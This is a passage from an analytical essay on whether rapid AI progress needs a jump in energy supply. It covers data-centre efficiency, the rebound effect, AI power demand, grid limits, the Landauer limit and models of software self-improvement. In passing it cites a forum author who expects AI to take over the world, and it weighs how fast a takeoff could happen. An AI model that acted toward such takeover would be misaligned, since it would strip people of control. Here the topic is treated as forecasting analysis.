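The growth of computing after 1970 is the clearest case so far of rapid progress without an energy jump, and it shows that the energy-jump claim is not a general law about technologies. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, because output per person in the United States grew more slowly in the decades of personal computers and the internet than in the two decades before 1970. A defender of the claim can still argue that one industry may advance rapidly by becoming more efficient, but that speeding up everything would need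 more energy.

### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

In the 2010s, several widely quoted forecasts assumed that the energy use of data centres would follow the growth in internet traffic. Eric Masanet and four colleagues checked this in a 2020 study in *Science* by adding up the servers, storage drives and network equipment in the world's data centres and estimating the power each kind used. Koomey (2020), a co-author of the study, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of "compute instances", virtual machines that each run like a separate computer, rose by 550 percent, while electricity use rose from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, or 6 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in electricity use accounts for only 3 percent of the growth in compute instances.

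Three changes reduced the electricity used per computing job. Servers became about four times as efficient. Operators ran many more jobs on each machine, so a job needed a fifth as many servers. Much of the work moved to very large data centres, which use a smaller share of their electricity for cooling.

The second of these gains can't be repeated indefinitely. Koomey and colleagues noted in 2011 that servers in ordinary businesses came close to full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Giving idle machines more work saves a lot of energy, but only until they are fully used. The 550 percent rise in compute instances is also an approximate measure of the work done, because an instance is not a fixed amount of arithmetic.

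Koomey and his co-authors thought existing methods could keep energy use roughly flat through one more doubling of demand. In *How much energy do data centers really use?*, Masanet and Lei (2020) warned that AI could outpace efficiency gains after that doubling, and it has. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres alone had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, whereas all data centres together drew an average of 23 gigawatts in 2018.

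### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, and people then use more of it. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving that this extra use cancels. If a new engine should save 100 litres of fuel a year, but its owner drives more and saves only 80, the rebound is 20 percent. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, greater efficiency increases total energy use. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal as steam engines improved.

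American vehicles give a rough idea of the size of the rebound effect. According to the EIA, average fuel economy rose from 12.0 miles per gallon in 1970 to 19.2 in 2024, while the average distance driven per vehicle rose from 9,976 to 11,071 miles a year. Annual fuel use per vehicle fell from 830 to 577 gallons, but it would have fallen to 520 with no extra driving. The extra driving therefore cancelled 57 of the 310 gallons that better fuel economy would have saved, or about 18 percent. This isn't a clean measurement, because incomes, fuel prices and the number of cars per household also changed. But it lies within the 10 to 30 percent that most studies of driving and home heating in rich countries find. Estimates for whole economies are much less certain, and many exceed 50 percent.

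The same calculation gives a very different result for data centres. If demand had stayed at its 2010 level, the efficiency of 2018 would have reduced their electricity use from 194 to about 32 terawatt-hours. Actual use in 2018 was 205, so growth in demand cancelled 107 percent of the saving. This is an upper limit on the rebound, because some of that growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, as more people bought smartphones and watched video online.

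In the rebound, people use a gain in efficiency to run more computation instead of reducing their electricity bills. This works against efforts to cut energy use, but it is the source of the extra output that matters for takeoff. The rebound is also one reason why energy use may rise as a *result* of an acceleration.

### Information and matter

Efficiency has replaced energy most successfully in processing and sending information. Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, estimates that the electricity needed to send a gigabyte has halved about every two years since 2000, to 0.06 kilowatt-hours in 2015. The average American vehicle used that much energy to travel about 50 metres. A message stays the same whether it takes a billion electrons or a thousand, so engineers can keep making the physical parts smaller. Computing also has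 an ultimate limit, but it has always been many orders of magnitude away.

Moving freight, heating a building and smelting metal can't be miniaturised as computing can, because they involve a fixed quantity of matter. Industry's energy use is also often close to the theoretical minimum already. Good aluminium smelters use about 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, roughly twice the minimum for the process. Vehicles took 54 years to improve their fuel economy by 60 percent, while computers improved their energy efficiency by the same proportion in about thirteen months at the pace of Koomey's law.

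Information can replace some use of energy and materials, as when a video call replaces a flight or a better design needs less metal. Hall, who has long worked with computers, doubts that this goes far enough. He grants that computer specialists have gained enormously, but thinks that for people in two of America's most common jobs, waitressing and truck driving, the benefit has been minor or even negative. He may underestimate how much a phone with a map helps drivers, but trucks still burn more than half as much fuel per mile as they did in 1970. Software that designed a perfect aluminium smelter could about double the metal made from each kilowatt-hour, but after that, making more metal would take more energy.

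## The power demand of AI in the 2020s

The electricity use of data centres was flat in the 2010s but is now rising because of AI. Companies that train and run large AI models are building data centres that each draw as much power as a city, and some of their leaders say electricity is their most serious shortage. Of current technologies, AI is therefore the most likely to need a jump in available energy.

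### The largest sites and training runs

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026 had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. Amazon runs that site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only computing equipment, and cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40 percent. Some of the estimates are based on satellite pictures of cooling equipment. About one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

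Since mid-2024 the record has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. The power figures in this table come from extending that trend backwards from New Carlisle, so they are only a rough guide to any one site. The computing figures are Epoch AI's estimates of how many Nvidia H100 chips would match each site's computing power, and the last is from its *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Date | Site with the most computing capacity | Capacity, in H100 chips | Record power on the trend, megawatts |
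|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 170 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 330 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 500 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 720 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 | 1,040 |

Computing capacity rose 15-fold in 26 months, while power demand rose about sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in power accounts for two-thirds of the growth in computing capacity, and more efficient chips account for the rest.

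A single training run, the long computation that produces a new model, usually takes up only part of such a site. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts how much power the largest run has drawn over time. The figure was well under a megawatt in the mid-2010s and is now more than 100 megawatts, about twenty times as much as for the run that produced GPT-3 in 2020. This growth is slightly slower than the yearly doubling Epoch AI finds, perhaps because companies publish less about their newest models.

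The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, wrote *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI. The report forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. If the largest run of mid-2025 drew 120 megawatts, power would have to double every year to reach the low end of that range by 2030, and grow 2.7-fold every year to reach the high end.

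### One gigawatt in a world of 3,650

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. The world generates roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 3,650 gigawatts, so the site uses 0.03 percent of the total.

World electricity use grew by 3 percent in 2025, which is equivalent to adding a gigawatt of supply every three or four days. A data centre that expands tenfold, from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt, uses about three days of that growth.

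The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, only about 1.5 percent of world generation. Their use grew by 17 percent that year, and that of AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent. The 17 percent increase was about 70 terawatt-hours, less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity use. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main causes of growth, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

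The share is larger in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of American electricity, and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. AI alone accounted for a few percent in mid-2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). By comparison, lighting uses 8 percent and air conditioning 12 percent.

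Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours, about 3 percent of global electricity demand. The increase from 2025 equals about six months of ordinary growth in world electricity use. Ostrovsky extends the recent trend and gets 100 gigawatts for AI data centres in the United States alone, close to the average of 120 gigawatts that all American industry used in 2025. At 70 percent of capacity, those data centres would use more than 600 terawatt-hours a year, which is hard to reconcile with the IEA's total for all data centres worldwide. EPRI forecasts more than 50 gigawatts, according to Modern Power Systems. The IEA's number is lower mainly because the agency expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to slow construction.

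Even the highest of these forecasts would not be a jump by AI Impacts' measure. American electricity generation has grown by an average of only about 2 gigawatts a year since 2005. Reaching 100 gigawatts of AI capacity might add 13 gigawatts of average demand a year, equal to six to seven years of growth at the old rate. Subtracting the one year of growth expected anyway leaves an excess of five or six years, below the threshold of ten. It would still be the fastest growth in American electricity for decades, which would count against the view that supply can only grow slowly.

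### Why AI can outbid other users

AI companies can get power without waiting for total supply to grow, because they can pay more than almost anyone else. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Spread over five years, the lower figure comes to $10 billion a year. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $700 million a year, or 6 to 7 percent of the total, so if its price doubled, the owner's costs would rise by that same percentage.

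A data centre can easily outbid an aluminium smelter for the same power. Electricity may take up a third of the smelter's budget, so a price increase that the data centre could absorb would force the smelter to close before long.

Three of the AI data center sites that Epoch AI tracks, Denton and Helios in Texas and Lake Mariner in New York, began as Bitcoin mines. Their owners already had grid connections and found that they could earn more from AI companies than from mining Bitcoin. Switching that power from mining to AI increased AI's power use without increasing the country's.

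AI can't keep increasing its electricity use forever by displacing other buyers. Tenfold growth of this kind is possible for a buyer with 1 percent of the market but not for one with 20 percent. AI's share is currently much closer to 1 percent.

### Where the growth in training comes from

Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is the number of computing operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. The number of operations in a training run depends on its power, hardware efficiency and length.

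Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The power used for training has doubled each year, and hardware efficiency has grown by about 40 percent a year. Together, these account for growth of about 2.8 times a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 from other sources.

Longer runs account for only part of that factor. If they accounted for all of it, a run that took two weeks in 2020 would now take well over a year. Lower-precision arithmetic also contributes, because chips perform more operations per joule when they work with shorter numbers. If the two contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 1.3 a year, though this is a guess.

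*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition. That estimate is based on the cost of running models. Estimates for training them are often similar, but some are much higher.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 | 26% |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.4 | 12% |
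| Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic | 1.8 | 21% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 41% |
| Effective compute | 15 | 100% |

Algorithms contribute most to the growth in effective compute, followed by power. If power had stayed level and the other factors had grown as they did, effective compute would still have grown 7.5-fold a year.

Power accounts for more of the growth in a whole company's computing than in that of a single training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Power therefore supplied nearly 80 percent of the growth in raw computing, or 44 percent of the growth in effective compute if algorithms again improved threefold a year. Longer training runs do not add to the company's total, because its data centres already run all year. So power matters more for how much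 AI a company can operate than for how good its next model will be.

The figure of 7.5-fold growth without extra power is also too high, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need computing. Ostrovsky shows estimates that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent less than a quarter of their research and development computing money on final training runs. With less power, companies would have run fewer experiments, and algorithms would probably have improved more slowly, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

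The timing is a problem for the claim that a singularity needs a sudden jump in available energy. The electrical power used by the largest training runs had been rising for years, but the large expansion in AI hardware came after the technology had begun to succeed. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies bought the chips and the electricity to run them because they had seen what the models could do.

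### The thirteenfold fall in price

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the energy use of its hardware. Researchers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

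One example is a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of the questions correctly at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well at 0.04 cents per question.

A cost that falls to a thirteenth each year does not show that AI's energy use falls as fast. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 30 cents would have bought nearly 4 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an average American household for about three hours. Answering one multiple-choice question almost certainly took far less energy than that, so most of the price covered other things.

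Suppose a company charges 10 cents for a task. Electricity accounts for half a cent, chips and buildings for 5 cents, and profit for the remaining 4.5. A competitor appears, and the company cuts its price to 6 cents. Then chips and buildings become half as expensive, and the company cuts the price to 3.5 cents. The price has fallen by 65 percent, but the energy used per task hasn't changed. If the company then finds a model that does the task with half the computation, the energy per task falls too.

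Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so profit margins may affect the price. A commenter under their article raised the opposite problem, that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may be a subsidy from investors. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and the price of renting AI chips moved in opposite directions in 2026, so they can't both be a measure of energy.

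The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has nonetheless fallen at least tenfold a year recently, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Hardware efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.4 a year, so better software, smaller models and fuller use of each chip must account for the remaining factor of about seven. If algorithmic efficiency in training also improved that fast, power's share of the growth in effective compute would be about a fifth instead of a quarter.

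Total electricity use rises anyway, partly because of the rebound effect and partly because people ask AI to do harder tasks. According to Ostrovsky's figures, a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Making a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

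### Is power the bottleneck?

The serious version of the claim that power limits AI is that the world may have plenty of electricity and still fail to deliver a gigawatt to a particular site in Ohio by next summer. There is good evidence for this version.

Before a large new power station or data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study whether the lines can carry the load. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation. Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, and Horton warns of long waits for turbines and transformers.

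In late 2025, Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure each had a finished data centre standing empty in Santa Clara, California, because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them with power. Around the same time, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said his company had chips it couldn't plug in.

Electricity prices also suggest some strain on supply. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity cost 76 percent more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's demand forecasts more than actual demand. Texas, which has also added many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, had a much smaller increase.

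Companies can power data centres without the grid in several ways, and the quickest is to burn gas on site. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis running in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply nearby.

Generating power from gas on site is harder to do at scale. A data centre without a grid connection has no backup, and its power draw can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that the owner therefore needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand, so a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, which already have a waiting list. Only about a fifth of the American projects the agency tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building. The agency expects on-site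 gas to supply between 15 and 27 gigawatts by 2030.

Solar panels avoid the queue for turbines but need storage. In a sunny place, a panel averages about a quarter of its rated power over day and night, so a one-gigawatt site would need at least 4 gigawatts of panels. It would also need about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through sixteen hours of darkness and weak sun, whereas most battery systems today run down after a few hours. Cloudy weeks would require more panels and batteries, or a few gas turbines in reserve. This electricity is expensive, but a company that spends $10 billion a year on its site can afford it.

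The cheapest remedy may be for data centres to use less power when demand peaks. Grids have enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres gave up 0.25 percent of their annual consumption at peak times, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. However, owners with billions of dollars of chips want them running all the time, and large training runs are awkward to interrupt. The 76 gigawatts is also a national estimate, and a particular substation may have no spare capacity.

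Companies can also split a training run across several sites. The largest American power station has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, less than a single run might need by 2030. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, linked by fibre-optic cable, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

So far the shortages have delayed particular sites but have not stopped the industry's growth. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, while a power project typically spends five years getting connected, which suggests that developers have found ways around the queue. OpenAI's Abilene site grew from 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 to more than 0.8 by November, without the energy breakthrough Altman had spoken of.

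High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is also in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. As long as memory is the tightest limit, extra electricity would produce little extra AI. If chipmakers catch up with demand, power could become the tightest limit, and the IEA's caution about 2030 would seem justified. Progress would then slow, but algorithms and better chips would keep raising effective compute unless growth in power fell a long way.

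### Would a decline in oil stop AI?

Some people who expect oil production to decline are more pessimistic. They argue that energy return on investment is falling as the easy deposits run out. Ships, trucks and mining machines burn oil, and without them nobody could extract the copper, make the chips or pour the concrete for a data centre. They therefore expect AI to stall however efficient its software becomes, and some expect industrial civilisation to collapse.

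Data centres depend little on oil, which is mainly a transport fuel and generates less than 3 percent of the world's electricity. Gas and coal are the fossil fuels that AI depends on directly, and solar and wind power can increasingly replace them in electricity supply.

AI depends on oil indirectly, but only to a small extent. A rack of advanced AI servers weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 130 kilowatts, so racks drawing a gigawatt weigh about 10,500 tonnes. Flying them 11,000 kilometres from Taiwan to the United States, at 0.2 kilograms of fuel per tonne-kilometre, would take around 180,000 barrels of oil, which the world burns in two or three minutes. Mining, chipmaking and construction add a good deal more, but AI companies that can outbid smelters for electricity can also afford to outbid motorists for diesel.

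Scarcity would also push people towards substitutes. Electric vehicles become a better bargain as oil gets more expensive, and their worldwide electricity use already grew by 38 percent in 2025. People who expect an early collapse often cite *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study based on a computer model of the world economy, and a later comparison by the researcher Gaya Herrington, who found that real data had stayed close to two of the study's scenarios. Only one of those scenarios ends in collapse, and the data available at the time fit both. Critics also object that the model doesn't let renewable energy replace depleted fuels, when whether it can do so is what's in dispute.

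The war in Iran in 2026 partly tested how AI would cope with an oil shortage, because it threatened shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing, though it could slow construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf states. By November the largest AI data centre had passed one gigawatt. A temporary disruption is milder than a permanent decline, and a sudden worldwide collapse in oil supply would hurt AI along with everything else, starting with food. But a decline over decades would leave time to electrify trucks and mines, and AI companies would be among the last customers to run out of fuel.

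## An intelligence explosion on a fixed power supply

Extra power accounted for only about a quarter of the recent growth in effective compute for training AI, which raises the question of what AI could do without any. In the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good imagined, AI systems would do the research that improves AI. Much of that research concerns software, and better software can run on existing chips without a larger power supply.

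The most direct objection comes from physics. In a discussion of the essay *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* on the forum LessWrong, the essay's author calls the Landauer limit a "firebreak" against a fast takeoff. The author argues that computing takes energy, that an AI "just can't get energy from nowhere", and that physical supply grows slowly. The author still expects AI to take over the world, but over several years rather than weeks.

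The argument holds only if AI runs on ordinary computers, to which the limit applies, and those computers are close enough to the limit that better chips can't help much. A smarter AI must also need more operations, because otherwise it could get smarter on the power it already has.

### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer published the limit in 1961. One way to derive it is to imagine a memory cell as a box that holds a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for a 0 and on the right for a 1. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 without knowing what it held. We can do that by taking out the partition and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in.

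The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume it has left, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

At 27 °C (300 kelvin), erasing a bit releases at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. No memory design can avoid this, because erasing a bit lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

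Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, some 250 million times the minimum needed to erase one bit. But each operation erases several bits. Forethought allows ten for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, mostly because two numbers go in and only one comes out, so the ceiling is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips that use short numbers now perform about 10¹³ per joule, so they could improve by a factor of three million before reaching it.

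The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which could run each of its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy, though it would still need some to erase its errors. Nobody has built one that could run a large AI model.

### Is the brain near the limit?

A fixed power supply that still allows a three-millionfold improvement would do little to stop an intelligence explosion. But Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the physics of intelligence, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that most of that improvement is out of reach.

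One reason is that heat causes random errors. It flips a bit that sits behind an energy barrier E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit this probability is one half, which makes the bit useless. A chip that switches 10¹⁹ bits a second and has to run for two weeks without a mistake needs an error rate of about one in 10²⁵. By the same formula, this requires an energy of about 80 times the Landauer limit per bit.

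Wires are a bigger problem. Cannell estimates that an ordinary wire loses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for every nanometre. Sending one bit across a millimetre of chip therefore takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35 million times the Landauer limit. He concluded that the GPUs of 2021, the chips that run most AI, were only 10 to 100 times less efficient than practical limits allow. Epoch AI estimates that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more efficient, and Forethought uses this estimate.

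Cannell thinks the brain is up against the same limits. He estimates that its synapses, the junctions between neurons, carry out about 10¹⁴ multiplications a second on 10 watts (the usual figure for the whole brain is 20), or 10⁻¹³ joules each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about a sudden intelligence explosion, had written that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a millionfold improvement would leave each multiplication with only about one electronvolt, roughly the energy of a single reliable switch, whereas he estimates that an accurate multiplication takes about 100,000 charged particles.

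If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that had just matched the brain could still improve its hardware a millionfold, and might do so quickly. Takeoff would be slower if Cannell is right, because most of the possible improvement would already have happened by the time AI reached human level.

Many people doubt that the brain is so efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit. The nerves that tell a leg to kick, for instance, use far more energy than the few bits in the command would require. The blogger DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell with a post titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

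Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* helps to explain why they disagree. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, or about 8 million for each synapse. A detailed simulation of the electric currents in a synapse takes 1.2 million operations a second, and each operation erases several bits, so by this count the brain is close to the limit. But a simpler model of a neuron produces similar behaviour with about a hundredth as many operations. If all that matters is whether each neuron fires, the brain erases about 10¹¹ bits a second, which would take less than a billionth of a watt at the limit. Estimates of how close the brain is to the limit can therefore vary by ten orders of magnitude, depending on which parts of its activity count as computation.

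Mental tasks don't take a fixed amount of energy either. In one of Sandberg's examples, a person takes an hour to sort a list of a thousand items. The brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A computer needs roughly ten thousand comparisons to sort the list, which take well under a thousandth of a joule.

Cannell is probably right that conventional chips can become only ten to a few hundred times more energy-efficient, since an independent estimate supports this. But that limit doesn't mean an AI has to use its operations the way a brain does.

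### One gigawatt of minds

The largest AI data centres now draw about one gigawatt. If each mind used 20 watts, as the human brain does, a gigawatt would run 50 million minds. Cannell estimates that early human-level AIs would each use about a kilowatt, in which case a gigawatt would run one million.

A 2021 GPU could do arithmetic about as fast as a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs, so holding one such network would take about a thousand GPUs. Together, those GPUs could run a thousand copies of the network at the same time, using about a megawatt in total, or a kilowatt per copy.

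Because they wouldn't sleep, a million minds could put in as many research hours as 4.2 million people who work a 40-hour week. The world has around nine million full-time researchers across all fields.

Estimates like this have been very wrong before. The physicist Lawrence Krauss once calculated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, ten billion times Cannell's figure. Sandberg complained that anyone can get whatever energy figure they like by choosing how many operations to assume a brain performs.

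At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, drawing one kilowatt continuously costs $700 a year. Cannell put power and cooling at about $2,000 per mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that this is negligible for a worker of human ability. He compared energy efficiency to "cheese efficiency". An AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would be impractical, but nobody needs to plan for that. Even a machine 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would draw 200 kilowatts, which would cost $16 an hour, close to the minimum wage in several rich countries.

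Kokotajlo's point holds for the first human-level systems, and Cannell concedes it. But a low price for electricity doesn't mean a buyer could get ten thousand times as much, and Cannell's argument is about superintelligence, which he defines as a system that can outthink humanity as a whole. If each mind used a kilowatt, the world's electricity could run about 3.65 billion minds, fewer than half the number of human brains. An AI on such hardware couldn't go far beyond humanity's total brainpower without more power stations.

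This ceiling is flawed because it measures intelligence in brains. Most human brains aren't doing research, and those that are achieve very different amounts on the same 20 watts. A reader of Cannell's second essay asked why software couldn't have more of whatever separates Einstein from an average person. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates such differences. He sees no sign that any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived was ten times as able as Einstein or John von Neumann. He accepts that some programmers are ten times as productive as others, but attributes this partly to their starting young and concentrating for longer.

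His reply concedes a lot, because copies of an AI could all share a head start and long concentration, and a tenfold gain in research would then take no extra power. Human genius also shows only how far evolution got with a skull of limited size.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, rejected reasoning from physical limits in his answer to the firebreak argument. He thinks these limits are so far above today's computers that we can't use them to tell what an AI would be unable to do. He asked what difference it would make if the limits were ten orders of magnitude lower, and how anyone could know. He wrote that people might as well call a takeoff an "intelligence gust of warm wind" if the limits meant that it took a week instead of a day.

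The essay's author objected, correctly, that Gwern's figures were for quantum or reversible computers, and that the ceiling for ordinary ones is about 35 orders of magnitude lower. Gwern's question still matters, because even getting 200 times as much computation from one gigawatt would be an enormous change. *Bits per Joule*, a more formal treatment, concludes that thermodynamics rules out endless gains in efficiency but doesn't directly constrain AI in the near term.

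### When software improves itself

Landauer's limit caps the number of operations per joule, but not the useful results per operation. The firebreak argument therefore also depends on the assumption that AI will keep following the scaling laws known when the argument was made. These laws relate a language model's performance to its size and training data. As one commenter pointed out, they describe a particular method of training, and an AI could look for a better one.

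Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own software while the stock of chips and the power supply stay fixed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord sets out the usual model. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C computing power, so that the amount of AI labour is C × A. Efficiency then grows according to

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort, since two researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

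Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research staff, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The ratio λ/β is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of research input brings, so progress accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles efficiency.

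The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that λ is 0.6.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 years | 21 months |
| 1 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 3 months |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 4 weeks |

If the gain applied to running AI as well as training it, a thousandfold improvement would let one gigawatt run a billion minds instead of a million. Nobody has measured the ratio well enough to know which row is closest to the truth. Ord warns that small differences near the borderline lead to very different futures, and that all the available measurements are noisy.

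Ord also stresses a delay that the equation leaves out. An improvement can't help with the next one until somebody has put it to use, and he calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. Rewriting the program that surrounds a model may take seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, although it can still grow faster than exponentially for a while. Ord thinks even a simple speed-up could be dangerous, since AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

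Cannell argues that training takes too long for a takeoff within days. He estimated in 2023 that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and he supposed that each further step up would take ten times as many as the last. At the time, the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs. By November 2026, Colossus 2 alone had the capacity of 1.5 million of them, and at full speed it could do 10²⁶ operations in 19 hours. The next three steps would take it 8 days, 11 weeks and two years.

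So on a fixed power supply, an AI could improve by using more computation for only a few steps. After that, it would have to get more from each operation. If every generation made training ten times as efficient, the time per run would stay at 19 hours.

### How much room is left in software

Forethought roughly estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. The estimate compares a person's lifetime of learning, which takes about 10²⁴ operations, with the training of OpenAI's GPT-6, which Forethought assumes would take about 10²⁹. GPT-6 did not yet exist when Forethought wrote in March 2025. If each operation in training were as useful as one in a person's learning, training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because learning could be more efficient than it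 is in humans, who spend little of their lives in focused study and whose brains evolution had to build out of cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude.

Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. Colossus 2 would need more than twenty years to do 10³⁰ operations and about two to do 10²⁹, so models trained in 2026 probably used far fewer. If their abilities are comparable to a human learner's, the gap between them is therefore smaller than five orders of magnitude. The allowance for improving on human learning spans a factor of a million. The estimate is also about training, and there may be less room to reduce the computation needed to run a trained model.

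Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude with present technology and about 6 near the Landauer limit. Better chips need not draw more power, but someone would have to design and manufacture them first, so these gains would come more slowly than gains in software.

Cannell expects much less from software. He points out that programmers took only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of each generation of video-game hardware, and that no amount of cleverness will make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari console. He also argues that evolution and AI researchers independently arrived at neural networks, so a radically better design is unlikely to turn up. He has found room for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement here and there, and thinks AI will need much of that just to reach human level.

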